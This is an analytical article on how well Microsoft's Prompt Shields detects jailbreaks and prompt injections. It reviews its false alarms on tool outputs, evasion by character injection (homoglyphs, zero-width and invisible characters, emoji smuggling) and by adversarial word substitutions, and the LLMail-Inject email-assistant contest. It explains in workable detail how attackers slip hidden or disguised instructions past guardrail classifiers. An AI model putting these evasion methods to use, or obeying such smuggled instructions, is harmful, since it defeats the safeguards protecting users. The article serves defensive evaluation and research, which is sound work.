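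For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could flag only 6 harmless documents, a false positive rate of 0.006%. None of the tests above is large enough to show whether Prompt Shields comes close to that rate. It flagged none of the 399 harmless Deepset prompts, but that result is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.75%, which would produce 750 false alarms here. The 0.952 precision that Palit and Woods measured depends on three-quarters of their test prompts being attacks. With the same detection and false positive rates, this company would get about 5 true alerts and 7,400 false ones.

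Jacob and colleagues also measured detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms in this example. At that setting, Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of attacks, and Jacob and colleagues' own detector, trained with this kind of use in mind, caught 65.3%. Prompt Shields customers can't choose such a setting.

### False alarms on what tools return

The harmless texts in most benchmarks are questions, emails or web pages, but an agent's tools often return other material, such as database records or short confirmations. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested how fifteen detectors handle this material, but did not include Prompt Shields.

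Liu took two benchmarks that simulate agents at work, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any LLM or attacker. This guaranteed that the tools' outputs were harmless. To produce attacks, he planted instructions in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output "injected" if it had changed.

False positive rates on the harmless outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. The detector PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. Because an agent makes several calls per task, and each can trigger a false alarm, this detector would have interrupted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks.

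Detection rates varied just as much from one benchmark to another. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a widely used set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. The best detector on both agent benchmarks was trained on text in the form that agents receive, and its training data did not overlap with any of the test sets. It caught 82.2% of the main AgentDojo injections and flagged none of that benchmark's harmless outputs, so the task is feasible for a small classifier.

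No one outside Microsoft can run the same audit on Prompt Shields, because its training data is secret. Developers also can't infer how it behaves on tool outputs from its low false positive rates on prompts, because that inference would have been badly wrong for ProtectAI's detector.

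## How does character injection get past Prompt Shields?

Prompt Shields caught about 90% of jailbreaks written in ordinary characters. In 2024 Mindgard also tried altering the characters, and at least one alteration reduced detection to zero. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, whose final version appeared in August 2025, Hackett and colleagues tested twelve such techniques. They call the method character injection, which means changing, adding or hiding characters so that a classifier misreads text that the model behind it can still understand.

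### What happens to "Hello"

Computers store text as numbers, one for each character, under a standard called Unicode. The English "o" and the Russian "о" have different numbers, although most fonts draw them the same way. If someone writes "Hello" with the Russian letter at the end, a reader won't notice, but the software receives a different string.

Character injection affects a classifier because the classifier works on tokens, the pieces that a tokenizer splits text into. "Hello" is so common that a tokenizer will often have a single token for it. If a Russian "о" replaces the last letter, the tokenizer has no token for the whole word and breaks it up, perhaps into "Hell" and "о". If there is a space after every letter, it produces five separate letters. A classifier that has learned to associate a word with attacks has learned this for the word's usual token. The fragments rarely appeared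 in its training data, so they add little to the score. If enough of the words that signal an attack are broken up this way, the score drops below the threshold.

The LLM also receives unusual tokens, but it has learned from far more text than Prompt Shields has, including plenty of typos, slang and badly converted documents. It can also use the rest of the sentence to work out a damaged word. Character injection depends on this difference, because the attacker gains nothing if the LLM can't read the text either.

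"Emoji smuggling" exploits a different gap by hiding text in variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally adjust the look of the character before them. Unicode has 256 of these, according to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), so every possible byte can have its own selector. "Hello" fits into five selectors attached to a single emoji.

According to Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, the tokenizers of the affected guardrails strip out this hidden text before classification. The classifier then evaluates only the emoji, for which "no attack" is the correct verdict. But LLM tokenizers generally keep the selectors. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* found that more than 90% of the selectors take three tokens each in one of Meta's Llama models and four in the other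 models examined. The hidden "Hello" would therefore reach an LLM as roughly 15 to 20 tokens.

Variation selectors affect only appearance in normal text, so a classifier on its own can reasonably discard them. This becomes a problem because the application sends the LLM the original text, with the selectors still in it. Mindgard could test Prompt Shields only as a black box, so this explanation is an inference. But if the service does discard the hidden text, every attack hidden this way should pass, and Mindgard reports that every one did.

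### The twelve techniques

| Group | Techniques | What happens to "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike substitutions | Accents, homoglyphs, digits for letters, full-width letters, underline marks | It becomes "Hélló" or "H3ll0", or keeps its appearance but contains a Russian "о" |
| Spacing, invisible and missing characters | Spaces, zero-width spaces, deleted letters | It becomes "H e l l o" or "Hllo", or looks normal but has invisible characters between the letters |
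| Reordering | Bidirectional text, upside-down text | The computer stores its letters in a different order, or it appears upside down |
| Hidden text | Emoji smuggling, Unicode tags | The reader sees an emoji or nothing at all |

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o". Full-width letters are wide forms of Latin letters, intended for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. Bidirectional text uses Unicode controls for mixing English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. These controls can make characters appear on screen in a different order from the one stored in memory. Unicode tags are another set of invisible characters, which correspond to the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation.

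A human reader would notice some of these techniques but not others. This doesn't matter in a jailbreak, where the attacker types the text. In a document attack, an email with digits in the middle of many words might make Bob suspicious, so Eve would do better with homoglyphs or invisible characters, unless she has already hidden the whole passage in white text.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, found that homoglyphs and invisible characters survived delivery over SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android and iPhones. Email and PDF files go through other software, which may treat these characters differently.

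A classifier can't flag every unusual character without also flagging many harmless emails. French and Portuguese, two of the languages Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on, use accents, and many ordinary emoji contain a variation selector or an invisible joining character.

### Where the idea comes from

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues set out the theory in *Bad Characters* (2021). They considered only changes that a human reader can't see, and sorted them into invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. For a deletion, they insert an extra letter followed by a backspace code, so the screen shows the original word while the software still processes the extra letter. In the later study, Hackett and colleagues use "deletion" to mean removing letters outright.

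Boucher and colleagues used trial and error to search for the most damaging places to make these changes. Their program started with 32 random candidates. In each of up to ten rounds, it combined candidates and kept the versions that worked best. In most experiments, it made at most five changes per text. On 250 abusive comments, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic content classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on the classifier, probably because its tokenizer discards them.

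That last result shows that discarding invisible characters can either protect a classifier or defeat it. Discarding them restores a visible word they interrupt, but leaves the classifier with nothing to detect when they carry the entire message.

One experiment by Boucher and colleagues is relevant to Microsoft's decision to return only a verdict without a score. They attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tried to force each of these three answers in turn. One of the three was always correct, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any changes to the text. The attack succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with access to the model's scores and up to 79.6% with only its answers. This suggests that withholding the score won't do much to stop an attacker who can make many queries. The result is limited as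 evidence about Prompt Shields, however, because the model had a different task and the experiment placed no limit on queries.

Many of Mindgard's techniques don't need a search. For example, putting a space between all the letters of a prompt is a fixed operation, so an attacker can do it without feedback from the classifier. garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, now includes a test based on *Bad Characters* that follows what its documentation calls the "just try everything" strategy.

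*Bad Characters* supports only part of the case against guardrails. Its attacks were meant to make models fail, and they worked on both classifiers and models that had to understand the text. A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them useless. To get past Prompt Shields, an attacker needs the classifier to fail while the LLM still understands the text. Today's LLMs are better able to understand altered text than the models of 2021, some of which replaced any unfamiliar token with a generic "unknown" marker and so lost its content.

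### Mindgard's results from 2024

Mindgard's 2024 test altered jailbreak prompts by adding accents, using homoglyphs, replacing letters with digits, and inserting spaces or zero-width spaces. Prompt Shields detected 89.03% of the unaltered jailbreaks. Relative to that baseline, four of the techniques reduced detection by between 78.24% and 100%, while zero-width spaces increased it by 12.32%.

Mindgard doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but only relative changes make sense. Detection can't fall by 100 points from 89.03%, and a rise of 12.32 points would take it above 100%. A relative increase of 12.32% brings it to 89.03% × 1.1232 ≈ 100%. On this reading, the least effective of the four successful techniques cut detection to about 19%, the most effective cut it to zero, and Prompt Shields caught every jailbreak that contained zero-width spaces.

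The zero-width characters must have affected the classifier's verdict, because detection would have stayed at 89.03% if it had ignored them, as IBM's classifier apparently did. Microsoft may have trained the classifier on these characters, or something in the service may treat them as suspicious. The test included no harmless prompts with zero-width spaces, so it can't show whether the classifier recognises disguised jailbreaks or flags anything containing the character. Flagging anything with the character would cause false alarms, since web pages sometimes use zero-width spaces to mark where a long word may break.

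Mindgard ran the same techniques against AI Text Moderation, the Azure filter for hate speech and similar content, and reduced its detection by between 83.05% and 100%. Character injection is therefore a problem for text classifiers more broadly, not just those that detect attacks.

Mindgard also tried seven methods that change whole words, such as swapping in synonyms or misspellings. These reduced detection by 5.13% to 12.82% for Prompt Shields, compared with up to 58.49% for AI Text Moderation. The Prompt Shields figures equal 4 and 10 prompts out of 78, so Mindgard may have calculated them differently from the character results. Under either calculation, Prompt Shields still caught more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, so in 2024 it was far more vulnerable to character injection than to word changes.

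### The results from 2025

Hackett and colleagues found that character injection got 60.15% of jailbreaks and 71.98% of prompt injections past Prompt Shields, averaged over the techniques. This evasion rate, which they call "attack success rate", is the share of altered texts that the classifier labels harmless. It doesn't measure how GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the guardrail, would have responded to those texts.

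Each figure includes attacks that Prompt Shields would have missed without any disguise. For jailbreaks, applying twelve techniques to 78 prompts produces 936 altered texts, and Prompt Shields missed 60.15% of them, or 563. It also missed 8 of the 78 original prompts, which would account for 96 of those misses across the twelve techniques. Character injection therefore added 467 misses, or about 50 percentage points.

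| | Missed before alteration | Missed after alteration, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 10.26% | 60.15% | 49.89 points |
| Injections | 41.08% | 71.98% | 30.90 points |

The 31-point figure for injections is less reliable, because the baseline seems to cover more prompts than the 476 in the evasion tests. If Hackett and colleagues chose those 476 because Prompt Shields had caught them undisguised, the baseline for those prompts would be zero and the disguise would account for all 72 points. If the 476 were harder to detect than the rest, the disguise would account for fewer than 31 points.

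If the baselines do apply, Prompt Shields' detection rate fell by 56% for jailbreaks, from 89.74% to 39.85%, and by 52% for prompt injections, from 58.92% to 28.02%. Character injection therefore seems to have worked about equally well on both. Prompt injections have the higher evasion rate because Prompt Shields detected fewer of them to begin with.

An average over twelve techniques also understates the risk, because an attacker can choose the most effective one. Mindgard reports that emoji smuggling got past Prompt Shields every time. If that holds for both jailbreaks and injections, and the averages weight all techniques equally, the other eleven had an average evasion rate of about 57% for jailbreaks and 69% for injections.

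The study's averages for each technique cover all six guardrails, so they don't show how well Prompt Shields itself performed. An average evasion rate of 80% could include one product that caught every altered text, if the other five missed nearly all of them. Mindgard's statement that zero-width characters, Unicode tags and homoglyphs "routinely fooled classifiers" also covers all the guardrails together, though in 2024 zero-width characters had made Prompt Shields more accurate.

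It is also hard to tell whether Prompt Shields improved between the two tests. The 2024 ranges imply an average evasion rate of 68% to 76% across the five techniques, compared with 60.15% in 2025. But the 2025 test included seven more techniques, and those may have been less effective. Both tests also appear to have used the check for user prompts, so the rates for hostile documents could be different.

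### Does the altered text still work on the model?

Text that passes the classifier is useless for an attack if the LLM can't interpret it. This is the main objection to using evasion rates to measure danger. In an extreme case, someone could evade every guardrail in the study by replacing an attack with random letters.

Hackett and colleagues claim in their abstract that their methods evade detection "while maintaining adversarial utility", meaning that the altered attacks would still work, but they concede in the paper that they measured this only loosely. Mindgard still made the stronger claim in a December 2025 post, which describes text altered with homoglyphs, zero-width characters and spacing tricks as readable to LLMs. The claim is plausible for many of the techniques, but a company that sells attack testing should support it with a count of how often a model obeyed the altered instructions.

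Techniques that leave the letters visible and in their original order are most likely to work. People write "naive" with or without the accent and have used digits for letters online for decades, so a large model will have seen both many times. It should also be able to read full-width letters and an occasional homoglyph. Text with spaces between all the letters is harder to read, particularly in long passages where word boundaries become unclear. Whether the model can read text with deleted letters depends on how many are missing. Upside-down and reordered text require the model to reconstruct the sentence, which a small model like GPT-4o-mini may not do reliably. This ranking is a judgement based on how the techniques work, since the study doesn't report whether the model obeyed the instructions under each one.

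Hidden text is the most doubtful case, even though emoji smuggling has the highest evasion rate. The variation selectors reach the LLM as tokens that don't resemble the words they encode. FireTail's *peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern llms* (2026), a blog post by a security vendor, describes a model that carried out commands hidden in an emoji once the prompt explained how to decode them. In one demonstration, the visible part of the prompt also said that the user was in a hurry and wanted no explanation, and the model printed the harmless phrase specified in the hidden text.

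An attacker who must supply decoding instructions loses much of the advantage, because those instructions are ordinary visible text that the classifier can detect. Microsoft's list of attack classes includes encoding attacks, so Prompt Shields should flag a request to decode hidden characters and obey the result. We don't know whether it would, because FireTail's demonstration tested how the model responded, while Mindgard's experiment tested the guardrail. The 100% evasion rate may therefore describe texts that many models would treat as a meaningless emoji.

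One report describes hidden instructions passing a guardrail other than Prompt Shields, Meta's LlamaFirewall. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), tests by the company Trendyol included a question about the capital of France that contained an invisible order to ignore earlier instructions and just say "hey", and LlamaFirewall approved it. This second-hand account is better evidence that the guardrail failed than that models reliably obey such text.

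The objection is weaker for an attacker who alters only a few characters. Eve only has to disguise enough of the suspicious words in her email to lower the score. Boucher and colleagues severely degraded a toxicity classifier's performance with five changes or fewer per comment, and a modern LLM could probably still understand a paragraph with five odd letters. The published averages don't show whether so few changes would be enough to get past Prompt Shields.

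Disguising an attack can also be worthwhile even if it makes the attack less effective. Suppose that the chance of an attack passing the classifier is independent of the chance that the model obeys it. An unaltered jailbreak passes 10.26% of the time and an altered one 60.15%, so the attacker benefits if the altered version keeps more than 17% of the original's effect on the model (10.26 / 60.15 = 0.17). For injections, it has to keep more than 57% (41.08 / 71.98 = 0.57), because so many of them pass without any disguise. Accents or digits could plausibly meet that requirement on a large model, but emoji smuggling without decoding instructions probably couldn't.

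## How much do adversarial word changes add?

Hackett and colleagues also tested word changes called adversarial perturbations, in which an algorithm picks synonyms and typos to flip the classifier's verdict. On average, these changes got 12.98% of jailbreaks past Prompt Shields, compared with 60.15% for character injection. The gap was smaller for prompt injections, at 62.91% for word changes and 71.98% for character injection. All these figures include attacks that Prompt Shields misses without any changes, and such attacks make up most of the 12.98%.

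### Ranking the words, then changing them

As Hackett and colleagues describe it, the algorithm first estimates how much each word influences the verdict, for example by removing the word and measuring how far the score falls. It then changes the most influential words one at a time, checking the verdict after each change, until the classifier no longer flags the text. A single change can be enough, as an example in *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows. When the algorithm replaced "perfect" with "spotless" in a review praising a "perfect" performance, the classifier's verdict changed from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

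Suppose an imaginary classifier detects party invitations and flags any text that scores 0.5 or more. It gives "Bring cake and balloons to Anna's party tonight" a score of 0.92. An attacker who wants the invitation to pass removes each word in turn, with these invented results:

| Word removed | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | Invitation |
| party | 0.70 | Invitation |
| balloons | 0.77 | Invitation |
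| cake | 0.82 | Invitation |
| tonight | 0.90 | Invitation |
| Any of the other four | 0.92 | Invitation |

The scores show which words to change first. Replacing "party" with "gathering" might lower the score to 0.72, then replacing "balloons" with "streamers" might lower it to 0.58, and replacing "cake" with "pudding" to 0.48, which is below the threshold. That takes 12 queries: one for the original, eight for the removals and three for the replacements.

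An attacker who sees only the verdict learns nothing from the first nine queries, because the verdict is the same every time. The replacements are just as uninformative. "Gathering" is useful, but it doesn't change the verdict, so a search that keeps only changes with a visible effect would discard it. Even if the attacker knew exactly three words had to change and had one substitute for each word, there would be 56 combinations to try.

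### Three ways to change a word

The researchers ran eight algorithms from TextAttack, an open-source toolkit. TextFooler, PWWS and Alzantot replace words with synonyms. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a large electronic thesaurus, while the other two look for words with similar numerical representations. BAE and BERT-Attack hide a word and use BERT, a small language model, to generate possible replacements.

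DeepWordBug and Pruthi misspell words by adding, removing or swapping letters. TextBugger combines misspellings with synonyms. The toolkit's version can also use look-alike letters, so it overlaps with character injection.

Not all eight attacks fit the two-stage description. In Morris and colleagues' versions, the Pruthi attack tries changes throughout the text without ranking the words first, and the Alzantot attack repeatedly combines and alters a population of candidate texts.

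The toolkit is also built for classifiers that return scores, but Microsoft's documented response for Prompt Shields contains only true or false. Hackett and colleagues presumably converted the verdicts into numbers such as 1 and 0. Most words would then have tied for importance, as in the party example, and the algorithms would have changed them in a more or less arbitrary order.

### One to four more jailbreaks per method

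The published jailbreak rates all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 78. Prompt Shields missed between 9 and 12 altered prompts, depending on the method. In total, it missed 81 of 624 attempts, which matches the reported 12.98%.

Prompt Shields missed 8 of the 78 prompts before any changes. If the 81 misses across the eight word-change methods include those 8 for every method, the changes added 17 misses, or 2.7 percentage points, whereas character injection added about 50 points. On that count, BAE, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and TextFooler added one miss each, Alzantot two, Pruthi three, and DeepWordBug and PWWS four each. In 2024, Mindgard also found that word changes had only a weak effect on jailbreak detection.

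An attacker could try every method, though. If the 17 additional misses were all different prompts, 25 of the 78 prompts, or 32%, could get past Prompt Shields. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 12, or 15%. The published rates don't show which figure is closer to the true total.

Hackett and colleagues say the rates are low because jailbreaks are longer and more complex, so changing individual words has less effect. This is plausible, since three replacements would not have been enough if Anna's invitation had also mentioned presents, music and a guest list.

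### How much of the injection rate is new?

The evasion rate for injections was 62.91% with word changes, about 22 points above the 41.08% that Prompt Shields missed without them. But the 41.08% seems to cover the larger set of 650 prompts, not the 476 used in the evasion tests. The other guardrails' injection baselines are also consistent with 650 prompts.

Hackett and colleagues cut the set from 650 prompts to 476 by removing those they considered jailbreaks. Since Prompt Shields is better at catching jailbreaks, the remaining prompts were probably harder for it than the full set. If it caught the 174 removed prompts at the same rate as the other jailbreaks, 89.74%, it would have caught about 156 of them and 227 of the 476 injections. In that case, it missed 52% of the injections before any change, and the word changes added only about 11 points to that rate.

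The true figure could be from about 7 points, if Prompt Shields caught all 174 removed prompts, to about 43, if it caught none. The same assumption would reduce the gain from character injection on these prompts from 31 points to about 20. Running Prompt Shields on the 476 unaltered prompts would give the true figure, and the researchers may already have that result.

The study reports an average of 62.91%, but its results for the individual methods average 63.81%. No whole number of misses in 3,808 attempts (eight methods on 476 prompts) gives 62.91%, so the reported average may come from a different run or contain an error. The difference is about 34 altered texts and doesn't affect the conclusions.

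### Borrowing a ranking from an open model

An attacker who can't see a classifier's scores can use another classifier's scores to choose which words to change. This could work because classifiers trained separately for the same task probably give weight to some of the same words. Hackett and colleagues tested this by ranking the words with ProtectAI's second detector, which anyone can download, and then sending the altered texts to Prompt Shields.

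The table converts the published percentages into numbers of prompts. "Direct" means the attack used only Prompt Shields' own verdicts. These are the study's "baseline" results, but they already include word changes.

| Method | Jailbreaks missed of 78, direct | With borrowed ranking | Injections missed of 476, direct | With borrowed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 9 | 10 | 300 | 338 |
| BERT-Attack | 9 | 11 | 311 | 348 |
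| DeepWordBug | 12 | 14 | 303 | 321 |
| Alzantot | 10 | 10 | 295 | 343 |
| Pruthi | 11 | 9 | 296 | 293 |
| PWWS | 12 | 15 | 292 | 341 |
| TextBugger | 9 | 12 | 333 | 337 |
| TextFooler | 9 | 10 | 300 | 343 |

PWWS got the most jailbreaks through, at 19.23%, and BERT-Attack got the most injections through, at 73.11%. Alzantot got no more jailbreaks through than before, and Pruthi did slightly worse on both sets.

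The study reports the improvements as relative changes, which make the jailbreak results look stronger than they are. TextBugger's 33.33% improvement on jailbreaks, the largest in the study, means 12 missed prompts instead of 9, a gain of 3.8 percentage points. PWWS's improvement on injections was only 16.78%, but that means 49 more missed prompts, a gain of 10.3 percentage points.

Across all eight methods, the ranking borrowed from ProtectAI's detector produced 10 more misses in 624 jailbreak attempts (1.6 percentage points) and 234 more in 3,808 injection attempts (6.1 points). The jailbreak increase is too small to show much. The detector was also a poor guide for jailbreaks because ProtectAI didn't train it to detect them, which is why the researchers left it out of their own jailbreak tests.

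The injection result is more convincing, since seven of the eight methods improved, five of them by roughly 8 to 10 points. But Alzantot's gain is among the largest, which is odd because the standard version doesn't rank words, so a better ranking shouldn't help it. Hackett and colleagues may have modified it to use a ranking, or something else may have changed between the two runs. Alzantot's results can also vary from run to run because it makes random choices. Hackett and colleagues report no repeated runs and no comparison with a randomly shuffled ranking, either of which would help to separate these explanations. They also say the reasons for the transfer remain unclear.

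### Does hiding the scores help?

The other five guardrails in the study exposed their scores, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how much word changes increased the share of attacks that each guardrail missed, in percentage points. The problem of the two different sets affects all the injection figures.

| Guardrail | Scores visible | Added for jailbreaks | Added for injections |
|---|---|---|---|
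| Nvidia NeMo Guard | Yes | 52 | Not tested |
| Vijil | Yes | 36 | 14 |
| ProtectAI, first version | Yes | 23 | 33 |
| ProtectAI, second version | Yes | Not tested | 52 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Yes | 13 | 3 |
| Prompt Shields | No | 3 | 22 |

Prompt Shields had the smallest increase for jailbreaks, as we'd expect if hiding scores helps. But for injections, Vijil's detector and Prompt Guard had smaller increases even though the attacker could see their scores. The guardrails also differ in their training data and thresholds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding scores. That would require attacking the same classifier with and without access to its scores. Boucher and colleagues did this for a different task, and the attacker did almost equally well either way.

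Better search methods also make hiding scores less effective. In the party example, the attacker could use only the verdicts, first replacing all eight words at once, which brings the score below 0.5, and then restoring them one by one. If restoring a word brings back the "invitation" verdict, the attacker replaces it again. After nine queries, only "party", "balloons" and "cake" are still replaced.

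In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested methods that broadly work by swapping random words for synonyms until the verdict flips, then trying to make the altered text more like the original. LBA, the method they propose, also tracks which positions in the text have flipped the verdict and uses that record to choose what to test next.

The methods that used only the classifier's verdicts fooled a BERT classifier 87% of the time on film reviews averaging 215 words, with a limit of 400 queries per review. TextFooler, which used the classifier's scores, succeeded 40% of the time with the same limit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because TextFooler rejects replacements that change the meaning too much, while the verdict-only methods' random start only checks that each synonym is the same part of speech. The older verdict-only methods also changed more of the text, between 14% and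 23% of the words, compared with 3% in TextFooler's successful attacks and 4% for LBA.

Needing 400 queries would hardly slow an attacker. Microsoft's preview documentation listed a limit of 1,000 requests per 10 seconds, which is enough to send all 400 in four seconds. If the attacker used their own Azure account, the intended victim would presumably see no alerts until the finished email arrived. Microsoft could still notice hundreds of nearly identical texts from one customer, if it looks for them.

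The classifiers in *LBA* judged reviews and news articles, so the success rates don't apply to Prompt Shields. Still, hiding the scores seems to give modest protection. It disrupts the simplest algorithms, which is probably one reason they added so little on jailbreaks, but an attacker can get around it with a different search method or a word ranking from another model.

### Is the altered text still the same attack?

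A "no attack" verdict doesn't help an attacker if the new wording changes the instruction. Character injection can also cause this problem, but a word with an odd letter in it is usually still the same word, while a replacement may mean something else. The search adds to the problem because it looks for any change that makes the classifier label the text harmless, including changes that make it less harmful.

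In the examples that Hackett and colleagues publish from successful evasions, some of the word changes alter the meaning of the prompt. Alzantot changed "financial" to "finance", which makes no real difference, but BERT-Attack changed a request for "sensitive" information about a patient into one for "specific" information, which is a different and possibly legitimate request. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, changed "disregard" to "cut" and "demand" to "postulate". WordNet groups words by sense, and "cut" can mean "disregard" when someone cuts an acquaintance at a party, but cutting a set of guidelines means something else. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) criticises existing methods for ignoring such differences between senses, and reports that four widely used ways of replacing words produce a large share of invalid substitutes.

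In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether altered reviews kept their meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4. The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar until people, on average, agreed or very nearly agreed that the meaning was kept. Its success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found that people tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning, whichever attack had chosen them.

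PWWS and BERT-Attack, the two methods that did best against Prompt Shields with a borrowed word ranking, have some of the weakest safeguards against changing a text's meaning. In TextAttack, PWWS doesn't check whether the meaning has changed. BERT-Attack accepts a sentence whose similarity to the original is as low as 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, while BAE requires about 0.94. If Hackett and colleagues used TextAttack's default settings, some of the 348 injections that BERT-Attack got past Prompt Shields may no longer have been injections.

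However, an attacker can accept bad grammar as long as the model still follows the instruction, and LLMs can easily read typos such as Pruthi's "ake" for "fake". Guo and colleagues, who built LBA, had GPT-4o classify the texts that had fooled BERT. It gave 66% to 95% of LBA's altered texts their original label, depending on the dataset, but rated only 16% to 68% of them as fully understood. Recognising a garbled review as positive is also easier than carrying out a garbled instruction.

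The attacker also knows from the queries whether the original text gets through, and only has to alter it if it doesn't. Even a reworded version that the assistant rarely obeys is then an improvement over text that is blocked.

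## What happened when hundreds of people attacked an email assistant behind it?

Hackett and colleagues recorded whether altered text got past Prompt Shields, but not whether a model then obeyed it. LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft organised with academic researchers, recorded both. Each participant played Eve, emailing a simulated assistant much like Bob's to try to make it send a message its user hadn't asked for. According to the resulting paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), 839 participants made 461,640 submissions between December 2024 and April 2025, containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Participants presumably often resubmitted a prompt to try it against a different defence.

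The contest isn't a fully independent test of Prompt Shields. Ten of the twelve organisers worked for Microsoft, which sells the classifier and developed two of the other defences in the contest. The other two organisers came from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. The attackers were outsiders, though, because Microsoft barred its own employees and anyone who worked or studied at either institution. The organisers released the submissions as a dataset, so other researchers can run their own detectors on them.

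### Forty levels

The contest had four scenarios, which differed in what the user asked and what the attacker had to achieve.

| Scenario | What the user asks for | What the attacker's email has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Make the assistant send an email |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | The same, with more emails competing for the model's attention |
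| 3 | An answer to a question about some topic | The same, but the assistant's search must also select the attacker's email |
| 4 | An answer to a question about some topic | The same as in scenario 3, but the email sent must contain sensitive data from the mailbox |

The organisers combined each scenario with two models and five defences, which gave 40 levels. One model was Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft. The other was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by their source. The defences were:

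- Prompt Shields
- TaskTracker, Microsoft's detector based on a model's internal activity
- an LLM judge, meaning a language model that reads the text and decides whether it contains an attack
- spotlighting, which marks the email as data
- all of these together

To solve a level, a participant had to write an email that the assistant retrieved, that passed the defence, and that made the model call its email tool to send a message with the right contents. Microsoft kept the name of the tool's command secret and removed it from incoming emails, so participants couldn't type the command themselves and had to get the model to produce it.

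Participants knew which defence each level used, which made them adaptive attackers. After each submission, they also learned which of the conditions their email had met. Someone whose email had got past the defence without triggering the tool could keep the disguise and revise the instruction. Eve wouldn't get this feedback from Bob's assistant.

In another respect, the contest was harder than a real attack, because participants never saw the model's reply. The overall winner, who competed alone as 0xSombra, complained in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) that a real attacker would first test on their own accounts. An attacker who can sign up for the same assistant as the victim can read its replies to test emails and find out why an attack failed.

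The scoring encouraged teams to work on the hardest levels. The first team to solve a level started with 40,000 points, and later teams started with somewhat less. Each team that solved it cut everyone's points for that level by 15%, so a level that ten teams had solved was worth about a fifth of its starting value. The competition also offered $10,000 in prizes in the first phase and $6,000 in the second.

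The organisers planned to close the first phase on 20 January 2025, but reserved the right to extend it if at least 10% of the 40 levels had each been solved by fewer than four teams. It ran until February, so at least four levels presumably met that condition on the planned closing date. The two best teams eventually solved 36 levels, and the next two solved 35.

### How many working attacks did the classifier catch?

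Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) calls the classifier "PromptShield", which is also the name of the detector that Jacob and colleagues built. But the post cites Zarfati's announcement for it, so the classifier must be the Azure product. *LLMail-Inject* calls this production classifier both "Prompt Shield" and "text-based classifier".

The table shows how many of the attacks that triggered the email tool each version of the classifier detected.

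| Classifier | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Version 2 | 67.8% | 48.7% |

Version 2 therefore missed about a third of the working attacks from phase 1 and just over half of those from phase 2. These figures are more useful for document attacks than those from Mindgard or from Palit and Woods, because the texts were emails that had already worked on a model. The emails presumably went through the document check, since Microsoft built it for this kind of text.

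The organisers used a threshold of 0.99, so an email counted as detected only if the classifier rated it as almost certainly an attack. Microsoft hasn't published the commercial service's threshold, which may be different.

The new version raised the detection rate by less than the change in attacks lowered it. On the same emails, version 2's detection rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than version 1's in phase 1 and 6.2 points higher in phase 2. But from phase 1 to phase 2, the rate fell by 17.9 points for version 1 and 19.1 points for version 2. A customer who received the upgrade while attackers were developing new emails could have had a lower detection rate than before.

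Microsoft changed much more than the classifier between the phases, which helps explain the drop. Phase 2, which started on 13 March 2025, reused two of the scenarios, but Microsoft added a blocklist to stop the emails that had succeeded in phase 1, including paraphrases of them. It also cleaned the incoming text, updated the other detectors, and reworded both the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the model from following instructions in emails. Participants therefore needed emails that were worded differently from the earlier ones and could overcome the new prompts. Emails that did both were evidently harder for Prompt Shields to recognise, even if their writers hadn't targeted it in particular.

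The first phase accounted for 370,724 submissions and the second for about 91,000, so the second phase's detection rates come from a smaller and more specialised set of attacks. They are probably a better guide than the first phase's rates to attacks by people who already know that the obvious methods fail, but a worse guide to the clumsy attempts that a company's mail server might also receive.

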